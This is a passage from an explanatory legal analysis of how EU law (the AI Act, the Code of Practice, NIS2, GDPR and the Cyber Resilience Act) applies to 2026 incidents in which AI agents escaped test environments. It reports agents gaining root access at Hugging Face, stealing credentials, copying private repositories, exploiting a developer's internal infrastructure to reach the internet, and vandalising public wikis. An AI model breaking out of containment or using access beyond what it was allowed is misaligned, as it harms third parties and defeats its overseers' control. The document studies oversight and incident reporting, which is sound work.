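If the agent had also copied the personal data of many EU residents, the fundamental rights category might apply too, with its 15-day deadline. The company would still have to file its first report within five days because of the cybersecurity breach. Other EU laws on cybersecurity and personal data have their own deadlines, some of them shorter.

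### How Article 73 differs

Article 73 uses the same definition of a serious incident but applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. They normally report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products, in the country where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where that was, it reports in the country where the organisation using the system has its place of business. An agent breach at OpenAI would ordinarily fall under Article 55 instead, because being dangerous doesn't by itself make a general-purpose model under test a high-risk system.

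The Code has no equivalent to the two-day deadline for widespread infringements. A widespread infringement is, roughly, unlawful conduct that harms interests shared by many people, such as public health, across several EU countries. Under the Commission's draft, the deadline applies only if the event also meets the definition of a serious incident.

Article 73 protects evidence more directly than the Code does. Providers must investigate without delay, but until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. The European Commission's draft gives changes to log files and configuration settings as examples of what to consider. The Code's Commitment 9 requires companies to keep documentation but has no similar rule against altering the system. After an agent escapes, the natural response is to shut down and rebuild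 the test environment, which could destroy the evidence of how the agent got out.

Under the draft, organisations using a high-risk system should tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours, and providers should answer the authorities within 24 hours. National authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures.

The Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version. The draft was unfinished, with placeholders in several lists and a sentence about certification bodies that stops after a colon.

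At the time, the Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus then postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the burden on companies partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

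It is less certain whether the Omnibus changed the start date of Article 73 itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026, though the page may be out of date. Steptoe notes that the Omnibus leaves the start date unchanged for any obligation it doesn't address. Even if Article 73 already applies, it probably has little effect for now, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems and most rules for those systems haven't started.

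The Omnibus also makes the division between national authorities and the AI Office less clear-cut. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence must report serious incidents directly to that office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The AI Office already monitors AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A company that built recruitment software on its own model might therefore have to report to the AI Office under both articles.

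## Applying the EU test to the 2026 incidents

None of the known incidents killed or injured anyone. They therefore have to be reported to the AI Office only if they led to one of the other three harms in Article 3(49), or were serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Commission's guidelines add to the list. On the published facts, the break-in at Hugging Face fits the added category well, but it is doubtful whether it fits the Act's own list. The RubyGems incident is borderline, and the German-language wiki incident probably falls outside both.

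These judgements are uncertain partly because the Act leaves many terms in the definition undefined or vague, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) says industry has broadly criticised. They also depend on the Act covering the model involved, which is doubtful for OpenAI's internal research model.

### Hugging Face and the Act's list of harms

**Property.** Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI's agents gained root access (full administrator control) to at least one of Hugging Face's live machines. They also obtained credentials for cloud systems, private networks, code repositories and a workplace messaging service, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

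But the harm was not serious by the standards in the Commission's draft guidance, which include whether the owner can still use the property and, as Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, points out, whether the damage is permanent. Hugging Face still has its code and could replace its credentials, and the published accounts describe no lasting damage to its machines.

The best counter-argument is that secrecy, once lost, can't be restored. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property as a form of property, so a court could treat copying four private code repositories as harm to property. OpenAI can delete its copies, which makes the loss less permanent than a theft by criminals. But strangers may have downloaded the private data that its agents placed in public repositories, and OpenAI can't delete those copies.

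**Fundamental rights.** EU data protection law exists to protect a fundamental right, so a breach of its obligations can count under this part of the test. The published accounts don't establish whether the private data the agents copied included personal data about people in the EU. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) states that most of the reported attacks by escaped agents exposed no personal data.

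Even if this breach exposed personal data, the test also requires that somebody infringed an obligation. A company can protect its data properly and still suffer a break-in, so the leak alone wouldn't show that Hugging Face broke the law. The AI Office might instead have to show that OpenAI handled people's data unlawfully by letting its agents copy it. One user's file would not meet the draft's large-scale requirement, though it might be enough under the Act's wording. A dataset containing the medical histories of 100,000 Europeans would probably satisfy both.

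**Critical infrastructure.** This part of the test fits worst. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from another EU law, which covers assets necessary for an essential service, such as electricity or drinking water. Many developers rely on Hugging Face, but it would be hard to show that an essential service depends on it. The disruption would also have to be serious and irreversible, but the accounts describe no prolonged outage.

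### Does the cybersecurity category reach further?

It does, because it requires none of the four harms. The Code leaves "serious" undefined here, but most people would call root access to a live machine, stolen credentials and copied source code serious.

The category arguably covers two attacks in the Hugging Face incident, one on an outside company and an earlier one on OpenAI. According to Avcioglu, the agents exploited vulnerabilities in OpenAI's research infrastructure to reach the internet, and turned an internal system for managing software packages into a message board. Even if the category covered only attacks on the provider, the breach of OpenAI's systems would qualify, assuming those systems were part of the infrastructure on which the model ran.

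The Commission's guidelines can't enlarge the Act's definition, but that matters less for OpenAI, which has signed the Code, than it would for Meta.

### Did OpenAI owe a report?

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, writing in October, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. They point out that the attack caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, and that the Commission's guidance on cybersecurity isn't binding. They cite Bastians and Herbosch's article for the view that the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack.

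If only the text of Article 3(49) counts, the contrary reading is probably right on property and infrastructure. It is weaker on fundamental rights, because ruling out an infringement requires knowing what was in the data. If the guidelines and the Code also count, OpenAI owed a report. This second reading is more realistic, because OpenAI chose to sign the Code as its way of showing compliance.

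The warning about future incidents applies to more than breaches carried out only by an unreleased model. If Meta's agents had broken in, the AI Office would have had to rely on guidelines that don't bind Meta. If the agents had found a public page that anyone could edit, there might have been no breach to report. The AI Office learned of a major escape partly because one of the models was already on sale and its developer had signed a voluntary code.

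### What the companies filed

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before going public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day, so the Commission must have heard within about a day. Counting from 20 July, the Code's five-day period ran until 25 July.

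A briefing isn't necessarily a formal report. The officials expected more information from both companies and had not decided whether to follow up more formally. OpenAI later filed a report on the Hugging Face incident. When journalists asked Virkkunen in November whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of this kind to the AI Office, she said yes, according to ECO. She didn't specify which of Anthropic's break-ins the reports covered.

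A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September.

Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the German-language wiki incident to the EU. Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent a report about it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post for the consultancy Future Prep, builds his argument on the same confirmation. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki one. Euractiv's account is probably better because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents.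 Other outlets may have thought the Commission's remarks about the Hugging Face report were about the wiki, which was in the news that week.

The spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, also warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", Hennis reports. A provider has to be precise about the measures it intends to take, because Article 55 requires information about possible corrective measures as well as about the incident. OpenAI's public promises after the Hugging Face incident included stricter network restrictions, more isolated test environments and better monitoring, according to Avcioglu. In a precise report, OpenAI would have to state which connections it had closed, on which systems, and who would check them before the next hacking test.

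Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

Euractiv notes that the one incident OpenAI reported appears to be its most serious, which suggests the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. The framework should reveal more incidents, but it doesn't show which ones OpenAI believes it must report to the AI Office.

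### RubyGems as a worked example

The facts to classify are a four-day halt to new registrations, more than 500 malicious files, the code that OpenAI's agents ran on RubyDoc.info's servers, and the agents' attempt to steal keys that would let them publish under other people's names.

The RubyGems incident doesn't appear to meet any of the four limbs of the EU test. Nobody suffered physical harm. The closure affected new accounts and lasted four days, so the disruption wasn't irreversible, even if RubyGems counts as critical infrastructure. The known facts don't include a large leak of personal data. As for property, volunteers and staff had to clean up, but the library remained usable.

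The cybersecurity category is harder to rule out. Running code on somebody else's server without permission is a break-in, while uploading junk through an ordinary account is abuse of a service, almost regardless of the number of files. Whether the break-in was "serious" depends mainly on whether the agents obtained any keys, which is still uncertain. Developers' computers often install updates automatically, so someone with the key to a popular package can send malicious code to thousands of companies at once.

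The table shows how different facts would change the result, assuming that the Act covered the model.

| Changed fact | Effect on the classification |
|---|---|
| 5,000 malicious files instead of 500 | Little by itself; what matters is who installed them |
| Registration closed for four weeks instead of four days | Still reversible, so not the infrastructure limb; a stronger case for harm to property if the owner lost substantial income |
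| The agents obtained a publishing key but never used it | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach |
| The agents used a key to send out a harmful update | A serious cybersecurity breach, and possibly serious harm to property |
| A hospital installed the update and a patient died as a result | Death, caused indirectly |
| The agents erased the documentation site and it had no backup | Probably serious harm to property |
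| The agents copied the account details of many EU developers | Possibly an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations |

In OpenAI's milder account, reported by Euractiv, its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. The company says it could not confirm the claim that they tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, the RubyGems incident was a nuisance rather than an attack. But the definition of a serious incident doesn't depend on motive, and an agent with a harmless purpose can still cause harm, for example by breaking into a server to get a document.

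The lack of confirmation also doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have reported the incident, because reasonable suspicion is enough under the Code. By 11 September OpenAI had confirmed that the agents were its own, and outside researchers had published evidence of an attempted theft. It was still unclear how serious the incident was. A cautious company would have filed a short report and explained its doubts, but the Code's wording didn't clearly require OpenAI to do so.

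Whether OpenAI was late also depends on the category. If it first learned of its agents' role on 11 September, a cybersecurity report was due by 16 September, two days before Euractiv's story. A report on harm to property or fundamental rights was not due until 26 September. If OpenAI had known since the summer, both deadlines had long passed.

The missing piece is the model, which OpenAI has never named. If it was unreleased, the exclusion for development before release would probably apply.

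### The wiki, the health portal and the other break-ins

Hennis applies the four limbs of the test to the German-language wiki incident and finds it hard to fit under any of them. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identifies an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. Agents' messages on a dormant wiki also fall far short of serious harm to property. The cybersecurity category is a poor fit too, because anyone may edit the wiki. It would be more relevant if the agents had succeeded in tampering with the site itself, but OpenAI disputes that they tried to.

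OpenAI's agents left messages on at least ten other sites. Each site needed only minor cleanup, but the incidents may look more serious when counted together. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system causes one incident on one occasion. The paper recommends that the guidance recognise harm that builds up over several occurrences or comes from interactions between systems. Its example is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination.

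The criticism applies only partly to the 2026 cases. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but they all belonged to OpenAI, so it was clear which company should report. It would be harder to tell if agents from two developers met on a public wiki and one passed on a stolen password that the other used. The Code handles this better than the draft because it covers incidents in which a company's model was involved, directly or indirectly, even if it wasn't the only cause. Under the Code, both companies would have to report if the resulting harm qualified.

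The Australian incident concerned Medicare's statistics portal, according to Fischer and Presta. Statistics are usually far less sensitive than patients' files, which weakens the case for serious harm. The definition doesn't require the harm to occur in Europe, but its part on fundamental rights concerns obligations under EU law, which would seldom protect Australian patients. An intrusion could still count as a serious cybersecurity breach if the Act covered the model.

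OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare incident before emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. A month would exceed the Code's longest deadline for a first report.

Anthropic's break-ins are a stronger cybersecurity case than the RubyGems incident, because outsiders' machines did run a malicious package that one of Anthropic's models had published. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. They also report that Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Not telling the public doesn't breach Article 55, which requires a report only to the authorities. Google has signed the Code, so it should have told the AI Office within five days of learning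 of any serious breach by a covered model.

The table assumes that the Act covers the model in each case.

| Incident | One of the Act's four harms? | Serious cybersecurity breach? | Known contact with the AI Office or Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Doubtful; depends mainly on personal data | Yes | Early briefing and a formal report |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | Probably not | Borderline | In contact, but no formal report by 18 September |
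| OpenAI: German-language wiki | No | Probably not | Accounts conflict; probably no formal report |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Probably not | Possible | – |
| OpenAI: training run of 20 September | No | Probably not | – |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Not on the known facts | Probably | Briefing before 30 July; further reports, coverage unclear |
| Google: three companies | Not on the known facts | Probably | – |
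| Meta; UK AI Security Institute | Too little detail to judge | Too little detail to judge | – |

This list may be incomplete. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU.

### Who reports when an outside evaluator ran the test

Article 55 places the duty to report on the model's provider, which here is the developer. A company such as Irregular doesn't become the provider by testing somebody else's model. According to Taylor Wessing, the draft guidance for high-risk systems also gives the provider primary responsibility.

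If Irregular left an internet connection open and a developer's model used it to break into a company, the developer has to report the break-in if it qualifies, because its model was involved, even though the evaluator made the mistake. The developer can blame the evaluator in its root cause analysis. One faulty setting at an evaluator with four clients could therefore lead to four separate reports, and the AI Office might be the first to notice that they describe the same fault.

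Timing is the difficult part, because the Code's deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. Suppose an evaluator sees a break-in on 1 June and tells the provider on 20 June. A five-day report is due on 25 June if the deadline runs from the day the provider was told, but on 6 June if the evaluator's knowledge counts as the provider's.

The first date fits the Code's wording better, particularly since the Code calls for external evaluators to be independent of the developer. But it gives developers a reason not to ask evaluators about incidents. The AI Office could respond by relying on Article 55's duty to "keep track of" serious incidents, since a developer does little to meet that duty if it hands over a model with reduced safeguards and arranges no way of hearing about an escape.

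A contract can close most of this gap. The developer could require the evaluator to report any suspected escape within 24 hours and to preserve the logs. The Commission's draft suggests 24 hours for organisations that use high-risk systems. A public evaluator such as the UK's AI Security Institute might not accept all those terms, but it has little reason to refuse to give prompt notice. The duty to report to the AI Office would stay with the developer.

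### When an agent escapes and harms nobody

An agent that leaves its test environment, reads a public web page and stops has not caused a serious incident, because all four parts of the definition require actual harm. OpenAI's training run of 20 September, in which an agent questioned an outside chatbot, was probably not a serious incident either.

Such an event still has consequences under the Code. Hennis points out that the Code mentions near misses three times, although the Act never does. A near miss can prompt reviews, and signatories must also draw on information about near misses when identifying systemic risks. The AI Office may therefore learn of a harmless escape through an updated model report, though possibly months later and only if the company concludes that the escape changed its view of the risk.

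How the agent got out could also matter. There may not have been a security breach if the agent simply used a connection that an engineer had left open. But if it attacked the developer's own servers to reach the internet, that might be a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model's infrastructure, even if no outsider was harmed.

On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. Under this reading, if that was a serious breach and the Act covered the model, the first report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face's live systems. But on 5 July the testing exclusion probably relieved OpenAI of any duty to report the server takeover, because GPT-5.6 Sol did not go on sale until 9 July and OpenAI never released the research model.

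## What the AI Office can do after an incident

After an incident, the AI Office can demand documents from the developer, test the model and order changes. The Commission can also fine the developer. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December, the AI Office had publicly used only its power to demand documents, in requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

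### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its compliance documents and any other information needed to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq.

The power to request information is probably the most useful one after an agent escapes, because most of the evidence is in the company's own records. The AI Office could ask OpenAI for its firewall settings on 7 July, the alert of 27 June and the name of whoever approved the return to hacking tests, none of which it could learn by testing the model.

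Mätzler reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could lead a company to think that answering is optional. Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI *system*. Under Article 101, however, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined for failing to comply with an Article 91 request.

### Testing the model

If the documents aren't enough, or the Act's panel of scientific experts issues an alert, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the provider describes its internal tests and safeguards. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

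The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off any logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't see the test questions.

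When it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because few people can test a frontier model and many of them have recently worked for a developer.

An evaluation could show whether a model tends to break out of test environments, but not how OpenAI had configured its environment in July. It could also cause another breach, because the experts may need a version of the model with few safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute has had incidents in its own tests. The regulation requires experts to protect confidential information but has no specific rule on confining the model during tests.

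### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its obligations or reduce a serious systemic risk. In extreme cases, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. For example, OpenAI might promise to have an outsider check that every test environment is isolated before a hacking test. If OpenAI broke that promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

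The procedural regulation also lets the Commission impose interim measures before formal proceedings begin. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence of an infringement. The Commission can then keep a model off the market while it investigates.

Removing a model from the market is a poor remedy for an escape during testing. OpenAI could keep testing GPT-5.6 Sol in California even if the Commission withdrew it from sale in the EU. The internal research model was never on sale. Suspending hacking tests until OpenAI had secured the environment would address the danger more directly. The Commission could try to order this as a risk-reduction measure, but OpenAI would probably reply that the Act excludes testing before release.

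Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a one-off penalty.

### Fines

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request for information properly, ignores an order under Article 93 or refuses access for an evaluation (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

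The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds, including refusing information or access. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for such refusals, of 1% or €7.5 million, but those figures match Article 99(5), a separate provision on AI systems that Mondaq describes. If the lower ceiling applied, a company could calculate that refusing information would cost less than admitting an infringement.

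Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can also see the documents the findings rely on, with confidential parts removed.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period. The overall limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends in court.

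### Alerts from scientists, staff and other companies

Article 90 allows the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, to alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks at EU level. The panel can also request information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert can lead to an evaluation under Article 92 even if the developer has reported nothing.

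In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its full powers began, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it appointed the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

The panel has 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, according to the European Commission. One member, Hjalmar Wijk, took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. That makes him unusually well informed, but OpenAI had asked for the investigation, so the Commission would have to consider his independence before appointing him to test an OpenAI model.

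A provider's employees and contractors can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions anonymously. An engineer who sees warnings like those of May and June could report them this way. Companies that build on another company's model can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through a separate channel, but they must identify themselves and give reasons for the complaint.

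The victims of an escaped agent may not be able to use any of these channels. The general complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. Helmut Leitner, for example, hosts the wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with messages, but he has no inside knowledge of OpenAI. Unless he builds products on a general-purpose model, he can only write to the AI Office informally.

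### Enforcement between August and December 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 10 August | The procedural regulation enters into force |
| 24 or 29 August | First requests for information to model providers |
| 9 October | Special meeting of the Scientific Panel on loss-of-control incidents; Virkkunen describes the requests |
| 14 October | Virkkunen's speech in Dublin; Euronews reports on the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
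| 6 November | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission reportedly has both companies' replies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports plans for formal proceedings |

Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents model providers and he has dealt with the AI Office on their behalf. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

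The Commission didn't name the recipients of the security requests. Virkkunen said it hadn't sent them to some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with those companies, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 9 October she told the Scientific Panel that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, Constantin reports. The Code of Practice has few specific rules on such containment. In Dublin five days later, Virkkunen said the Commission would "take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

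The questions of 6 November were more specific. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), from the French technology site KultureGeek, reports that the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek is also the source for the replies of 24 November. Bloomberg dates the Commission's questions about the breaches to October, so there may have been an earlier round, or Bloomberg's sources may have confused the two dates.

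Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December, with a possible delay until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Both accounts can be true, since the Commission may plan to open proceedings before deciding to do so.

The Commission can already demand information, evaluate models and order measures without opening formal proceedings. It uses formal proceedings to impose fines, so opening them would mainly signal that it was considering one. A fine could take a while, judging by the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph points out that the Commission opened several cases soon after that law's duties began to apply to the largest platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

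### What limits the AI Office

The AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. Virkkunen admitted that the office had learned of some incidents from the press. A request for information about further escapes can't fully solve this problem, because a company that hasn't searched its logs can honestly answer that it knows of none. The AI Office could instead ask how many test runs the company has reviewed and what it looked for, and use Anthropic's search of about 141,000 runs as a standard for comparison.

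Mondaq reports that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems under its exclusive supervision, but lists neither power for general-purpose models. An agent that OpenAI builds on its own model might count as one of those systems. If so, the AI Office could inspect OpenAI's premises, provided that the Act covered the agent during a test.

The AI Office is also short of staff. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the office. A report by Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

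The timing of the incidents makes a fine harder to justify. The duties under Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins happened before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission can still ask about them, but if it fined OpenAI for what happened in July, OpenAI could argue that no penalty was in force at the time. The Commission could answer that OpenAI already had those duties and knew that fines were coming. The procedural regulation doesn't exclude conduct before August 2026, but a rule on time limits probably can't settle the matter.

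The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after 2 August. Bloomberg's sources describe a possible case over inadequate risk assessment, which would fit, because a company that never corrected its assessment would still be in breach in the autumn. So would a company that never filed an incident report due in September. A misleading answer to the November questions would be a new infringement.

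The United States government may object to any penalty. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg notes that the investigations could increase tensions. Tech Policy Press reports that his administration's criticism grew as enforcement approached, around the time the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google. Researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". American objections could affect when the Commission uses those powers, though they don't reduce them. Virkkunen has pointed out that several US states are investigating too, which makes it harder to present the EU's questions as an attack on American companies.

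### Hungary's proposal for safety teams inside laboratories

In October, Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could slow or stop risky development, according to Bede's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Independent evaluators would have to be present in the laboratories that develop advanced models, Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports. They would be vetted in advance and have security clearance. Hungary also wants a network of national contact points for when a provider loses control of its model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Finland and Estonia have separately asked for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents.

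The proposal would make the AI Office less dependent on companies' own accounts. An EU expert at OpenAI on 5 July could have learned that agents had taken over an internal server and objected before hacking tests resumed two days later. Under the present rules, the AI Office can ask for the records only afterwards.

A few experts couldn't watch hundreds of thousands of test runs, however, so they would need access to automated alerts and the right to question staff. They might also come to share the company's view of acceptable risk after a year in its offices.

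The main obstacle is legal. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model, which is a much narrower power than keeping a permanent presence with authority to stop research, so the EU would probably have to amend the Act. The laboratories of OpenAI and Anthropic are also mainly in the United States, where EU officials can't enter them without permission. The EU could make access a condition of selling models in Europe, or the companies could grant it voluntarily. On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, called for the EU to pursue an international agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Such an agreement could give the teams a right of entry if the United States signed it.

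## Cybersecurity and data protection reports owed for the same incident

When an agent breaks into a company's servers, the company may have to report the breach under cybersecurity and data protection laws. Its duty to report under these laws doesn't depend on whether the model was on the market or whether the intruder was an AI.

These laws put the reporting duty on the victim or the maker of the flawed software, because their drafters assumed that the attacker would be a criminal who wouldn't file a report. An AI developer whose agent carries out an attack has a legal department and detailed records of what happened, but these laws usually don't require it to report. The victim must file most of the reports and may not know that an agent was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack and went to the police before it learned whose agents had done it.

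### Important services: NIS2

NIS2 is a 2022 EU directive that member states write into national law. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. They must report a "significant" incident to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or, in some countries, to another authority. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption, financial loss or damage to others. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, by contrast, requires actual harm.

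The organisation reports in three stages, according to the directive's text at Springlex (2022):

- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it sends an early warning, which says whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a notification with a first assessment of the severity and any "indicators of compromise", which are technical traces such as the network addresses the intruder used.
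- Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report.

Hannes Snellman's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations* explains that if the incident is still going on after that month, the organisation sends a progress report instead, then the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. The CSIRT should answer the early warning within 24 hours where possible, so reporting quickly also gets the victim help sooner.

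NIS2 places the reporting duty on the organisation whose own services are affected. When an AI developer's agent attacks somebody else, the developer's own services still work, so it normally has nothing to report even if the directive covers it. It can still report voluntarily, because NIS2 lets any organisation tell a CSIRT about significant incidents and near misses. The host of a small wiki like DseWiki is probably exempt because of its size.

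### Personal data: Article 33 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the duty to report on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. Under Article 33, the controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

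A company that only stores data for others must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. One break-in at a hosting company can therefore lead to many reports. If the private datasets that OpenAI's agents copied from Hugging Face contained Europeans' personal data, each customer who uploaded it may have had to notify an authority separately.

The attacker's identity can affect whom the victim has to notify. A company that has lost its customers' addresses to an unknown intruder has to assume that criminals have them. If an AI developer then confirms that its agent took the addresses, that nobody read them and that every copy has been deleted, the risk is much lower and the company may not have to notify its customers. The victim therefore benefits from hearing from the developer early. Article 33 doesn't require the developer to contact the victim, because that duty applies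 only to a company that handles the data on the victim's behalf.

### Flawed products: the Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers use one platform to report to ENISA and a coordinating CSIRT at the same time, according to Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024). ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that organisations that support open-source software must also report, to the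 extent that they help develop the product.

According to the guide at cyberresilienceact.eu, a vulnerability counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. An agent looking for the answers to a test doesn't clearly fit that phrase. In practice, the manufacturer will usually see only an unknown intruder and report it. But if the developer had already explained that its agent was responsible, the manufacturer could argue that no malicious actor was involved. That would be a poor reason not to report the flaw, because criminals can use it too. The duty to report severe incidents offers a way around this problem, since the guide describes that duty in terms of the effect on the product's security and doesn't mention malice.

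Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) notes that a customer complaint or a media report can start the manufacturer's reporting deadline, and that the duty to report covers products the manufacturer no longer supports. The duty isn't retroactive, so if a product was attacked in July and its manufacturer found out that month, the manufacturer did not have to report the attack under the CRA.

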